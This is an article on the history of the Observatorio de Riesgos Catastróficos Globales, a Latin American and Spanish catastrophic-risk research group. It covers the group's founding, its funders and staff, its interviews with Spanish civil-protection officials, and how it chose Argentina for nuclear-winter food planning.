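# The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales: Founding, Funding and Growth

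## What the Observatorio is and the terms needed to follow its history

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), or observatory of global catastrophic risks, is a small research and policy organization that works in Latin America and Spain on disasters of worldwide scale. Until 2023 it was called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG). Its staff write reports and take proposals to governments, mainly on food supply after harvests collapse, biological risks and artificial intelligence. ORCG defines its region as Brazil plus every sovereign state in the Americas and Europe where Spanish is both the official and the majority language, a total of 20 countries and about 680 million people. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, JuanGarcia and colleagues, 2023) listed seven people, including an intern and an affiliate, under a board of two. Six people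 signed a funding appeal in April 2025, which suggests a similar size two years later, though the signatories may not match the staff.

Most of the sources on ORCG are its own reports, yearly recaps and appeals for donations, and the appeals are written to persuade. There is little outside confirmation, though funders' grant pages confirm some of the money. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, mentions ORCG in one sentence, under its old name, as a think tank on Latin American perspectives. Both reviewers are connected to ORCG through their employer, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where one of ORCG's first board members held an affiliation and one of its first advisers worked.

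### Catastrophic and existential risk

ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide. Nuclear war is an example. ORCG has used nearly the same wording since at least May 2022, when Riesgos Catastróficos Globales called for experts to join its network.

ORCG's definition has no numerical threshold. Others in the field use one, but they disagree on what it should be. Sundaram and Mani cite work that sets it at a loss of at least 10% of the world's population, and up to 25%, which today would mean about 800 million to two billion deaths. Cremades (2026), introducing a survey of emerging threats in the journal *One Earth*, puts it at roughly a quarter of humanity dead, or severe disruption of the systems everyone depends on, such as food, energy or government. Covid-19 plausibly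 meets ORCG's definition but falls far short of the 10% threshold. A looser definition makes it easier to talk to a health ministry about outbreaks it has already dealt with, but it also means that a project can count as work on global catastrophic risk while addressing something much smaller than the disasters the organization's name refers to.

Existential risk is the narrower term, covering events that would kill everyone or cause a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long term potential". An asteroid large enough to wipe out the species would be an existential catastrophe. A nuclear war that starved a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. On the usual reading, existential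 risks are a minority of global catastrophic risks. A hazard such as a pandemic could in principle be either, depending on how many people it killed and whether the survivors could recover.

ORCG's first project concerned an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS), in which particles in the atmosphere block sunlight and harvests collapse. The best-known case is nuclear winter, caused by soot from burning cities. A supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact could have a similar effect. ORCG estimates that such an event could kill billions of people by causing hunger far from the original blast or eruption, so a country with good farmland and no nuclear weapons has reason to plan for one.

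### Why effective altruists pay for work on rare disasters

ORCG came out of the Spanish-speaking part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. The movement's donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk. They start from expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, a hypothetical disaster with a 1% chance per century of killing 800 million people has an expected toll of eight million deaths a century, or 80,000 a year.

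That is a large number, but malaria kills several times as many people every year, so a donor who considered only expected deaths would not give to nuclear winter work first. The case for doing so rests mostly on neglect and the long-term future. When few people work on a problem, the cheapest and most useful steps may not have been taken yet, and the next dollar may go further than it would in a crowded field. Founders Pledge, a group that directs giving by entrepreneurs, says its catastrophic-risk fund concentrates on "the gaps that matter most". Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who give great weight to the people who might live in later centuries. They would consider a disaster that prevented those people from ever living far worse than its immediate death toll.

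ORCG applies the argument from neglect to geography. Most organizations in the field are in English-speaking countries or in central and northern Europe, so ORCG reasons that a new one in Latin America should find better opportunities still open. There is some evidence that the region is neglected. Sundaram and Mani searched a large database of academic literature and found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of publications on these risks, against 3.4% from South America. They searched only English-language work, which must understate what people publish in Spanish and Portuguese, but the gap is too wide for language to explain all of it. It is less certain that the region offers better opportunities. It may be neglected because nobody has looked there or because the decisions that matter most are made elsewhere, and a count of papers doesn't show which.

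Donors of this kind also care about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization. If a ministry adopts a proposal that its own staff were about to write anyway, the counterfactual impact is close to zero, however good the proposal. Establishing counterfactual impact is much harder than listing publications or meetings.

### The funders

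The largest funder in ORCG's history is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco. Its staff first choose focus areas, then investigate possible grants within them and recommend the ones they favour. Much of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' grant entry, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, records an October 2024 award to ORCG on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and most of its work on catastrophic risk goes through two funds, one for advanced AI and one for biosecurity and pandemics. A third fund pays for research and projects that cut across risks, including support for the effective altruism movement. Choosing focus areas before judging applicants matters for a group like ORCG, because a project such as a plan to feed Argentina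 during a nuclear winter does not fit naturally into either of the two main funds.

Longview Philanthropy, in London, advises wealthy donors on where to give and makes grants from its own funds. Its specialists look for and recommend promising projects, so an applicant has to convince a small professional staff, much as at Open Philanthropy. ORCG (2024) credits Longview with supporting its work on the European Union's AI Act, including its part in drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

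Manifund is a funding platform in the San Francisco Bay Area where applicants post their proposals on a public page, and anyone can question them or offer money. Some of that money comes from regrantors, who receive a budget from a funder and can award grants from it on their own judgment, without a committee. In Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, its staff of two proposed to recruit more regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Manifund's grants tend to be small. Its *Global catastrophic risks* category shows $3.12 million over some 200 grants and similar awards, or about $15,000 each.

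The comments on ORCG's Manifund proposal, *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, give a fair idea of how such a funder thinks. A prospective backer found the projects reasonable and liked the senior people, partly from having worked a little with one of them. But the backer asked what the "95th percentile version" would look like, meaning an outcome better than 95 out of 100 realistic ones, and suspected that even this would miss the most important bottlenecks in AI and biology. The backer then wondered whether the real value lay in training junior staff or building a Spanish-speaking movement. A conventional foundation would more likely have asked whether the project would meet its stated aims. Asking how much good an unusually successful version could do favours projects with a small chance of a very large effect.

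Small online donors can live anywhere and decide for themselves whether to give, usually based on what ORCG has published. They can give through a page on the donation site Every.org, where the organization still appears as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. These donors rarely attach conditions, so ORCG can choose how to spend the money, but a group that pays salaries would need a great many of them.

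### Money and method

Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it has. When Sevilla and colleagues introduced the first team in March 2023, ORCG had three months of runway, enough for one report on food security.

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives donations and holds funds for a project that lacks charitable status. This lets a new group put off founding a charity until it knows whether it will last, and lets American donors claim a tax deduction for their gifts. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales was still looking for a sponsor in December 2022. Its later donation page lists Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland, as its sponsor.

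An earmarked grant is one that the recipient may spend only on a named project or subject. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* page describes a tightly earmarked grant of $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website of information on AI risk scenarios. Open Philanthropy also made a looser grant of $110,000 for AI policy research and diplomacy in the European Union and Latin America. ORCG could spend the second grant on quite different AI projects, but neither grant could pay for a workshop on laboratory safety. Earmarks make a single figure for runway misleading, because an organization can have a year's money for one programme and none for another. ORCG was in roughly that position in April 2025, when it announced that it had funds for AI governance but might have to drop everything else.

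ORCG uses "science diplomacy" to mean connecting officials with experts and giving officials evidence-based proposals. The phrase more often refers to scientific cooperation between states, or to scientists advising on foreign policy. ORCG's version is closer to what other organizations would call policy advice or advocacy, and it uses research reports to get meetings. A theory of change is a stated chain of steps from an organization's activities to the result it wants. ORCG's runs from getting a subject onto an institution's agenda to other countries copying the resulting policy, and the early steps are much easier to document than the late ones.

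### Timeline

ORCG has announced most of its milestones on the EA Forum, an online discussion board where the effective altruism movement does much of its public business. EA Forum's *Effective altruism in Spanish*, an index of posts, supplies the early dates, and a second EA Forum listing covers January 2024 to April 2025. The site's software dates each post, so the dates are reliable even where ORCG is the only source for the content. ORCG is also the only source for when it began. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) gives February 2023, well over a year after the first website. By late 2024, ORCG's appeals had narrowed to work outside AI, as in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* (JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas, 2024).

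| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2021 | Jaime Sevilla announces the first website | EA Forum |
| 17 March 2022 | An essay contest in Spanish opens; results follow on 15 July | EA Forum |
| 23 May 2022 | The project calls for experts to join its network | EA Forum |
| 15 December 2022 | The project advertises for staff | EA Forum |
| February 2023 | ORCG begins work, by its own account | JorgeTorresC and colleagues |
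| 3 March 2023 | ORCG introduces its first team | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 1 August 2023 | Sevilla publishes an appeal for funding | EA Forum |
| 14 December 2023 | ORCG publishes its first yearly recap, under its new name | JorgeTorresC and colleagues |
| 9 January 2024 | ORCG posts its main report on Latin America | EA Forum |
| October 2024 | ORCG wins the grant for AI Risk Explorer | Good Ventures |
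| 11 November 2024 | ORCG appeals for money for its work outside AI | JorgeTorresC and colleagues |
| 30 April 2025 | ORCG issues an emergency appeal for the same work | EA Forum |

The emergency appeal is ORCG's latest confirmed activity. The grant for AI Risk Explorer covered two years from October 2024, so ORCG probably had some money for AI work well into 2026, but the length of the grant doesn't show what the staff did with the money.

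## Starting the organization: the website, the pilot in Spain and the first team

ORCG began as a small Spanish-language website called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which Jaime Sevilla, then a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, announced on 14 September 2021. He had designed it with Juan García Martínez of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a worldwide harvest failure; Laura González, who helped coordinate the Spanish-speaking effective altruism community; and Jaime Andrés Fernández, who had no affiliation. Ayuda Efectiva, a Spanish foundation that passes donations on to charities it considers cost-effective, helped them launch the site and paid to maintain it.

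The site had a short introduction to global catastrophic risks, profiles of Spanish-speaking experts and a contact form. The founders hoped to reach people who searched for the subject in Spanish, and they planned to show the site to Spanish government officials who managed risk. It got little traffic at first, with fewer than 200 visits in January and February 2022, according to Sevilla (2022) in *Results of a Spanish-speaking essay contest about Global Catastrophic Risk*.

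The expert network started with three people: Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Cambridge centre, the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo in Valencia, and Ángela María Aristizábal of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In May 2022 Riesgos Catastróficos Globales opened it to any Spanish speaker working on a relevant subject, such as biological risks, extreme climate change, nuclear risk or new technologies. Applicants filled in a form and spoke with the team, and membership was free. ORCG still cited a network of experts in its November 2024 appeal, but did not name any members or describe anything the network had done.

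### Interviews with Spanish civil-protection officials

Sevilla, García and Aristizábal also wanted to change how governments handle these risks, and they started with Spain. Sevilla (2021) explains in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain* that they chose it because all three spoke Spanish, two were Spanish and one lived in Spain, and few people in the field worked outside Britain and the United States. They also hoped that Covid-19 had made officials more willing to listen. All three had other jobs, but they aimed to move Spanish risk management towards active foresight and to get plans written for nuclear war, pandemics, AI and failures of the food supply.

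García, Sevilla and Aristizabal say they went through the organization chart of every Spanish government department, listed 66 public bodies concerned with risk and picked the six that looked most relevant. Some did not reply, but one did, and the three used that contact to reach others. They think Sevilla's tie to Cambridge may have helped. They ended up with six interviews, but four were with regional or city bodies, so they seem to have departed from their national shortlist.

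The result was a 27-page report in November 2021, *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España* (Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal, 2021). It covers civil protection, the network of public bodies that plans for emergencies and coordinates the response. The six interviewees, all named, included Leonardo Marcos González, who ran the state directorate for civil protection, and Lieutenant Colonel Juan Esteban Rodas of the Military Emergencies Unit, a standing force for disasters. The other four led civil protection in the Madrid region, Andalusia, the city of Madrid and the city of Seville.

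Spanish civil protection has three levels. The state directorate can call on national resources, including the military unit. Each region has a coordinating body, and every municipality of more than 20,000 people must have its own team and plans. When an emergency starts, the responsible body brings together the relevant people, such as firefighters for a forest fire or health workers and funeral directors for a pandemic, and they meet regularly until it is over.

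A 2015 law sets out which risks need special plans, including forest fires, floods, severe weather, volcanoes, industrial and nuclear accidents, and war. Adding another requires changing the law, although regions can write their own plans for local problems, as Andalusia did for coastal pollution. Marcos said the law covers the most frequent serious risks. The interviewers were not convinced, because the system also plans for tsunamis, and the Andalusian official had to go back to the eighteenth-century Lisbon earthquake for an example. They never found out how the list was drawn up.

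General plans cover everything else. The text of the Ministerio del Interior's *Plan Estatal General de Emergencias de Protección Civil* (2020) confirms the interviewers' description of it as a plan mainly for non-specific emergencies that combine several risks. Marcos gave pandemics as an example. The interviewers liked the flexibility of this approach but found few efforts to anticipate risks that the law leaves out. The head of civil protection in Seville told them that administrations were more reactive than proactive and had usually begun a plan after a catastrophe, though he thought this was improving. His counterpart in the city of Madrid said that reacting was already "in our DNA" and that the lesson of Covid was to plan.

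Marcos, however, estimated that his directorate spent about two-thirds of its effort on preparation and split the rest equally between response and recovery. Both accounts can be true, because he counted response plans, tabletop exercises, training and drills as preparation. An agency can spend most of its year preparing for fires and floods in these ways without planning for failed harvests.

*Takeaways from our interviews of Spanish Civil Protection servants* (Sevilla, JuanGarcia and Aristizábal, 2021) summarized the findings in English for the EA Forum. A reader asked how open the officials were to planning for global catastrophes. Sevilla answered more bluntly than the report had, and said he was giving his own opinion. He wrote that officials cared a great deal about resilience but had "no patience for hypotheticals" and would not at that time consider plans for specific global catastrophic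 risks. One senior official thought a plan for solar storms was possible, but only with coordination across Europe.

The officials already knew about such events. Marcos brought up a solar storm that could disable the power grid. The day after the English summary appeared, Ruiz Boada presented slides for the same directorate, *Las catástrofes y Protección Civil* (2021), which gave Covid and solar storms as examples of low-probability, high-impact emergencies. The slides are good outside support for the interviewers' account. The directorate preferred to handle rare disasters through general plans and the duty of companies and citizens to protect themselves.

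Rodas said that his unit's calendar was full from the start of the year, and that without more resources it would have to drop an old priority to take on a new one. A proposal to prepare for nuclear winter would therefore have to compete with training for forest fires, which Spain has every summer.

Sevilla also relayed what the officials had told him about Covid. By his account, civil protection did almost nothing until the government declared a state of alarm in March 2020, then organized committees quickly and well. The military unit lacked expertise in pandemics and spent its time disinfecting buildings, even after it was obvious that the virus spread through the air. The three had not managed to interview the health ministry's alert centre, which was responsible for early warning, so his account does not include its view.

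Six interviews with senior people are good evidence of how they see their work, but weaker evidence of how well the system performs. The authors warned that they were not experts in law or civil protection and asked officials to help correct mistakes. The report still contains a few. It dates storm Filomena to January 2020, a year early, and its chapter on Seville illustrates the work of volunteers with San Fermín, a festival in Pamplona.

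Later documents give mixed evidence on the pilot's main finding. The *National Civil Protection Strategy* (DSN, 2024), from Spain's national security department, describes managing disaster risk "with an emphasis on prevention rather than response", as the pilot team wanted. But the guidelines that Spain's civil protection council approved in March 2026, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2026), updated the rules for floods, forest fires, severe weather and accidents with dangerous goods, which are all familiar hazards. There is no sign that the pilot influenced either document.

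### The agreement with Madrid and the essay contest

One of the interviews led to an invitation to help Madrid's city hall update its emergency plan. In December 2021 Sevilla expected to sign a collaboration agreement, and a year later Riesgos Catastróficos Globales reported having signed one. The agreement probably covered less than the organization's account suggests. The city had already held a public tender for the update and for a study of its emergency resources, and had awarded the work to Atos, a multinational technology consultancy, so any help from the three volunteers was in addition to a paid contractor's work. ORCG's yearly recaps for 2023 and 2024 list dozens of outputs and partners, but not Madrid's city hall.

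The founders also planned a second article, on Spanish risk management more widely, and a workshop where officials and researchers would discuss a regular assessment of new risks and a plan for disruptions to the food chain. The organization's December 2022 summary of the pilot mentioned only the report and the agreement, so the workshop and the article either did not happen or achieved little. The pilot's more lasting product was probably its method, which was to list the relevant institutions, interview their staff, write a report and use it to start working together. ORCG's later work in Latin America follows much the same order.

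In the spring of 2022 the founders held an essay contest for the general public. The call, *Concurso de ensayos sobre Riesgos Catastróficos Globales en Español*, offered prizes of up to €1,000 and set a deadline of 30 May. The money came from a regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. Sevilla expected about twenty entries and received 141. Visits to the website rose to 39,377 in three months. The contest cost around $10,000, or about $0.25 a visit and $70 an essay, and Sevilla concluded that contests were a cheap way to interest people in a subject.

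The figures look less good if the aim was to find people who could do the work. Sevilla's team discarded 103 entries as off-topic, badly argued, nearly empty or spam. It chose 11 finalists, or about $900 for each good essay. About 45 entries had nothing to do with global catastrophic risk, and only seven dealt with biological risks, although a pandemic was in its third year. Seven countries, led by the Dominican Republic and Guatemala, accounted for 88% of the visits, while Spain, where the pilot took place, accounted for 290 visits. Sevilla could not fully explain the pattern, because the team had emailed professors across Latin America without including trackable links.

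He left open whether the contest would turn up talent. None of the six people who won its seven prizes was in the team ORCG announced the following March, but Claudette Salinas, who had helped run the contest and judge the entries, did join.

### Why ORCG counts from February 2023

By the end of 2022 the project had a name, a website, a published report and an agreement with a city government, and it called itself an organization. But in the first yearly recap, JorgeTorresC and colleagues wrote that ORCG "emerged in February 2023" and described its output as the product of nine months of activity. Global Challenges Foundation's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the same date in almost identical words, so it does not independently confirm it.

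ORCG has not explained the choice. The most likely reason is that its first regular staff came together in February, since Sevilla later wrote that the new team had started operating that month and the founders announced it on 3 March. Before then, the work depended on people with jobs elsewhere and a few helpers, though some of it was paid, because the cost of the essay contest included salaries. It's reasonable for an organization to date its start from its first proper team.

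The start date affects how productive ORCG looks. In mid-2023 Riesgos Catastróficos Globales told donors that two large reports and ten articles since March were an unusually high output for a new organization. But the new team had inherited a name, a website, some contacts and a tested way of working from 17 months of earlier activity. This probably saved it some time, though less than it might have, because the contacts were in Spain and the team's first report was about Argentina.

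### The first team

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales advertised for staff on 15 December 2022, with applications due about a week later. It wanted researchers to compare risks and investigate projects, "scientific diplomats" to build ties with public bodies, managers to plan and oversee the work, and operations staff to handle money, hiring and logistics. The founders described the jobs by function and did not advertise for specialists such as a virologist, a crop scientist or a machine-learning engineer. The organization was also seeking $733,000 in funding.

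Eleven weeks later Sevilla and colleagues introduced seven people, four of them Colombian, two Mexican and one Spanish.

| Name | Role | Nationality | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jorge Torres Celis | Project coordinator | Colombian | Geologist with a master's in Earth sciences; five years in geoscience and research management |
| Mónica Ulloa Ruiz | Policy transfer officer | Colombian | Anthropologist with a master's in social studies of science; over five years on environmental and social impact studies |
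| Daniela Tiznado | Policy transfer officer | Mexican | Food industry engineer who had worked on new food technologies |
| Roberto Tinoco | Science diplomat | Colombian | Lawyer; 11 years in government on trade, foreign relations, security and defence |
| Andrea Castillo Martínez | Operations manager | Colombian | Business administrator and finance specialist; over ten years' experience |
| Claudette Salinas Leyva | Governance research affiliate | Mexican | Lawyer and researcher; consultant to the United Nations Foundation on future generations |
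| Guillem Bas Graells | Intern for policy transfer and diplomacy | Spanish | International relations graduate with a master's in security and technology; think-tank work on emerging technologies |

Tiznado's training suited the first project, on food after a loss of sunlight, and Bas already had an interest in AI governance. The team had no technical AI researcher and nobody with a background in medicine or epidemiology, although disease surveillance was one of the three priorities.

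There is a good argument for hiring this way. ORCG maintains in its theory of change that generic recommendations can be useless or even harmful, and that officials listen to people who understand their institutions and have earned their trust. If that is right, a lawyer with 11 years in the Colombian government is more useful in a ministry than a specialist in soot particles. An anthropologist used to mapping who has a stake in a decision also has a relevant skill. Generalists can also move from one risk to another as opportunities and funding arise, which mattered to a team with three months of funding. An experienced administrator was useful even in a group of seven, because someone had to run contracts and accounts across several countries.

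The drawback was that the staff had to acquire their expertise on the job. Sevilla praised them in mid-2023 for gaining "in-depth expertise" in a short time, and ORCG says that one purpose of its long reports is to help the team understand a subject that is new to it. The early reports were therefore partly a way to train the staff, who had to rely on others to catch their mistakes. ALLFED was a partner in one of the four reports of 2023, and outside experts reviewed the one on infectious disease in Guatemala. A ministry's own scientists would have reason to question advice on disease surveillance from people who had started on the subject that year.

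The team's local knowledge was also limited. Its first report was on Argentina, but it had no Argentine member, and a Colombian lawyer shares a language with Argentine officials but not a legal system or former colleagues. I don't think the project hired generalists over specialists purely by choice. The essay contest had drawn very few strong entries on any specific risk, and a project with three months' funding could not offer much to an established scientist.

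### The board, the advisers and the fiscal sponsor

The team reported to a board of two, Sevilla and García. By then Sevilla was director of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and García was research manager at ALLFED. *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI*, an event page from Catalyze Impact, a non-profit that helps new AI safety groups, calls Sevilla a co-founder of both Epoch and ORCG. Aristizábal, the third member of the pilot, had moved to ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and became an adviser. Rios Rojas was also an adviser.

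The two-member board gave the new organization some of the expertise that its staff lacked. García knew the research on food in a nuclear winter, and Sevilla knew AI and was well known to people who might fund the project. But both had demanding jobs elsewhere, which left the daily coordination to Torres, who was new to the field. The board also had no third member to break a tie.

Their other employers were also ORCG's partners. ALLFED worked on one of the 2023 reports, and that year's recap also lists a paper with Epoch. ORCG disclosed both ties, and working with people one knows is not improper. But ALLFED promotes preparation for the kind of disaster that ORCG chose for its first project, so García was overseeing a choice that also served his employer's mission. A board member from outside the field could have tested whether that project was the best place to start.

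ORCG's fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, is a US 501(c)(3) public charity, according to the donation page of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. The arrangement suited a group that expected to raise its money in the United States, since an American tax deduction doesn't help most donors in Bogotá or Madrid. It also meant that ORCG did not have to found its own charity at the start, which may be why ORCG dates its beginning from when it became active rather than from a legal founding.

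### Staff and leadership to the end of 2024

ORCG did not publish a yearly staff list, so the bylines on its announcements are the best guide to who was on the team, though a rough one. For example, only three of the seven new team members signed the post that introduced them all.

Torres, who posts as JorgeTorresC, quickly became the organization's public voice. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the EA Forum, lists him as lead author of 12 posts between March 2023 and December 2024. Torres, Ulloa, Bas, Tinoco, Salinas, Sevilla and García signed the December 2023 recap. Tiznado and Castillo did not, and they may have left by then or may not have worked on the text.

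In February 2024 ORCG advertised three posts: a policy officer for AI, another for global catastrophic risks in general, and a scientific diplomat. *We seek professionals to identify, prevent, and mitigate Global Catastrophic Risks* (JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues, 2024) offered $2,000 a month for 40 hours of remote work a week. Recruits would be independent contractors, with a one-month trial and then a renewable six-month contract. Short contracts make sense for an employer that doesn't know whether it will have money next year. They also make it hard to attract or keep a specialist with other offers, so the terms reinforced the pattern of the first hires. ORCG did not announce who got the jobs. Michelle Bruno is a new name among the signatories of the April 2025 appeal.

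That post is also the last ORCG announcement with Sevilla's name on it. Torres, García and Bas signed the November 2024 appeal without him, and ORCG's recap of that year twice calls García "our director". There was no public handover. The singular "our director" suggests that García had taken on an executive job, as does his speaking for ORCG in a Colombian newspaper, but the title alone does not prove it, because he had sat on the board of directors since 2023. It is unclear whether he gave up his post at ALLFED.

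The core team was fairly stable for an organization that hired on short contracts. Torres, Ulloa, Tinoco and Bas all signed the 2025 appeal, so at least four of the original seven were probably there throughout 2024. Bas, who was an intern in March 2023, rose furthest, and his EA Forum profile gives his role as ORCG's AI Policy Lead.

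## Choosing risks, countries and a route to influence

The founders had already picked three subjects when they introduced their first team in March 2023: food during a nuclear winter, disease surveillance in Latin America, and the regulation of AI in Spain. Sevilla and colleagues called the choice provisional. They said they had looked for the risks where work in Spanish-speaking countries could most reduce global danger, and they gave a different kind of reason for each subject.

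The team chose food because Argentina and Uruguay might be able to feed themselves after a loss of sunlight. It chose disease because the region was weak in prevention and detection, which the 2021 Global Health Security Index, a comparison of countries' readiness for epidemics, had listed as priorities there. The team thought health ministries could copy measures from better-prepared countries, such as a dedicated biosafety office. It chose AI because Spain was to be a testing ground for the European Union's AI rules, and the team expected to be able to reach the Spanish secretariat in charge.

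ORCG set out its strategy more fully in a theory of change, written around the end of 2023. It expanded its case for working on disease, citing research that placed Central and South America among the regions where new infections were most likely to emerge, and counting three laboratories of the highest biosafety level in Brazil and Argentina. The case for working on AI was weaker by then, because it rested largely on Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU, which ran only for the second half of 2023.

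ORCG does not appear to have scored these three risks against the ones it left out. In ORCG's main report on Latin America, the staff list climate change and asteroid impacts among the global catastrophic risks, but say they chose the three because scientists and politicians had generally neglected them, at least from the angle ORCG took. That is a fair reason for a team of seven to leave climate change to others. But two of the three subjects were also the board members' own fields, food for García and AI for Sevilla, and that expertise probably mattered as much as any comparison.

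### How ORCG arrived at Argentina

ORCG was more systematic about countries. It says it looks for advantages and vulnerabilities and doesn't simply follow chance openings. It scores countries in decision matrices, consults experts, and uses meetings with officials to find out whether anyone wants to act. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (2023) includes a complete matrix for 14 Spanish-speaking countries. It assumes a very severe nuclear winter, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. These six countries came out on top, with the weight of each criterion in brackets:

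| Country | Total | People fed without adapting (40%) | Supply chains (20%) | Share of own population fed (20%) | Gain from adapting (10%) | Government effectiveness (5%) | Political stability (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.00 | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Uruguay | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Chile | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
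| Panama | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Costa Rica | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Mexico | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.31 | −0.64 |

Argentina ranks first because it could feed so many people. Without that criterion it would come fifth, behind Uruguay, Panama, Costa Rica and Chile. If ORCG had halved the criterion's weight to 20% and scaled up the others, Argentina would still have come first, but only narrowly. The heavy weight makes sense if the aim is to export food in a famine, since Uruguay might feed itself but is too small to feed many others.

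The matrix is a poorer guide to where a plan would do the most good. Only the "gain from adapting" column measures how much a country's own people would benefit from preparing, and it counts for 10%. Argentina scored zero on it, apparently because the model behind the scores showed the country feeding its whole population without adaptation. *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*, a later journal article, estimates that without adaptation Argentina's output could fall to 30% of its present level, leaving about 1,500 kilocalories per person per day, which would mean a national famine. With adaptation, the country could produce three to six times what its population needs. If these estimates are right, Argentina is less safe than the matrix implied, and a plan would do more good there.

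ORCG wanted to influence governments, but the matrix has no column for whether officials would listen. The experts don't seem to have influenced the choice of country much. Four of the five international experts interviewed for the report worked for ALLFED, ORCG's partner, and they discussed how to model Argentina and which measures to prioritize, so Argentina had probably already been chosen.

The clearest sign of political will came late too, in a foreword dated June 2023, about two months after the report first appeared. In it, Silvia La Ruffa, executive secretary of SINAGIR, Argentina's national risk-management system, noted that the national disaster plan did not cover a loss of sunlight. She invited the organization to join SINAGIR's advisory council of civil-society groups and said she hoped the report's recommendations would feed into the plan for 2024–2030, which 19 technical commissions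 were then drafting. The timing was very good for the team, though it is unclear whether they knew about the new plan when they chose Argentina.

The matrix seems to have changed some minds. When the founders advertised for staff in December 2022, they expected to turn next to Mexico, Colombia and Chile, and they were thinking of studying tropical countries for their work on nuclear winter. Argentina was not one of the three countries they named, and it is not a tropical country.

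### Grilo's ranking and the case for Brazil

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk on the EA Forum, ranked the countries differently in March 2023. In a comment on the announcement of the new team, he put Brazil first in Latin America with 4.08 basis points of future potential, Mexico second with 3.62 and Argentina third with 2.62.

A basis point is a hundredth of 1%. Grilo uses "future potential" to mean the total happiness he expects the whole future to contain. His figure for Brazil, 4.08 basis points, means that if the country completely avoided the food shocks from any sunlight-reducing disaster between 2024 and 2100, the expected value of the future would rise by 0.0408%. Even a small percentage matters because it is a share of all that expected happiness. Brazil's figure is also close to that of Poland, which ranks tenth in the world with 4.14 basis points.

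Grilo (2023), in *Future benefits of mitigating food shocks caused by abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios*, built the underlying model as a chain in which soot cuts harvests and smaller harvests mean fewer calories per person. He used past data to convert lost calories into lost income, and lost income into a change in how democratic a country is. From that change he predicted the country's average score on 14 indices, eight of them suggested by ChatGPT, of things like democracy, health and happiness. He then averaged the scores across countries, weighting each by the size of its economy, on the assumption that rich countries have more influence over the future. Finally, he guessed how far the world would recover, including a 25% chance that a fall in the global score would make the future better.

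These estimates apply only if a disaster happens, so Grilo (2023) weighted them by probability in *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*. He put the chance of a global nuclear war by 2100 at 17.5%, extrapolating from an online community's forecasts, and the chance of a very large volcanic eruption at one in six.

According to the model, protecting people from famine makes the expected future worse in 59 of the 145 countries, because it preserves the influence of undemocratic states. China scores −44.9. A reader, Stan Pinsent, objected that people don't usually hesitate to treat tropical diseases in dictatorships. Grilo agreed that the result clashed with how most people feel and said he was unsure whether his measure was the right one. He had already warned readers to take all the results "with a big grain of salt". The estimates are also very imprecise. Poland's runs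 from −5.64 to 21.9 (5th to 95th percentile), a range far wider than the gap of 1.46 between Brazil and Argentina.

ORCG began with Argentina anyway for several reasons. The simplest is timing, because a group with three months' funding was not going to start again in Brazil. The team had named Argentina and Uruguay as promising on 3 March, Grilo posted his first model the next day and the combined ranking on 28 March, and the Argentina report came out on 27 April.

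The report also left Brazil out of its matrix because its aim was to find the most promising Spanish-speaking places. None of the seven people on the first team was Brazilian.

The two rankings also measure different things. Grilo credits a country with protecting its own economy and institutions, which favours Brazil and Mexico, the largest economies in Latin America. He gives no credit for food it might export, which was the main reason for choosing Argentina. In ORCG's matrix, Mexico could feed only about a tenth of its people without adapting. That counts against it there, but a large shock counts in its favour in Grilo's model because it is treated as harm to prevent.

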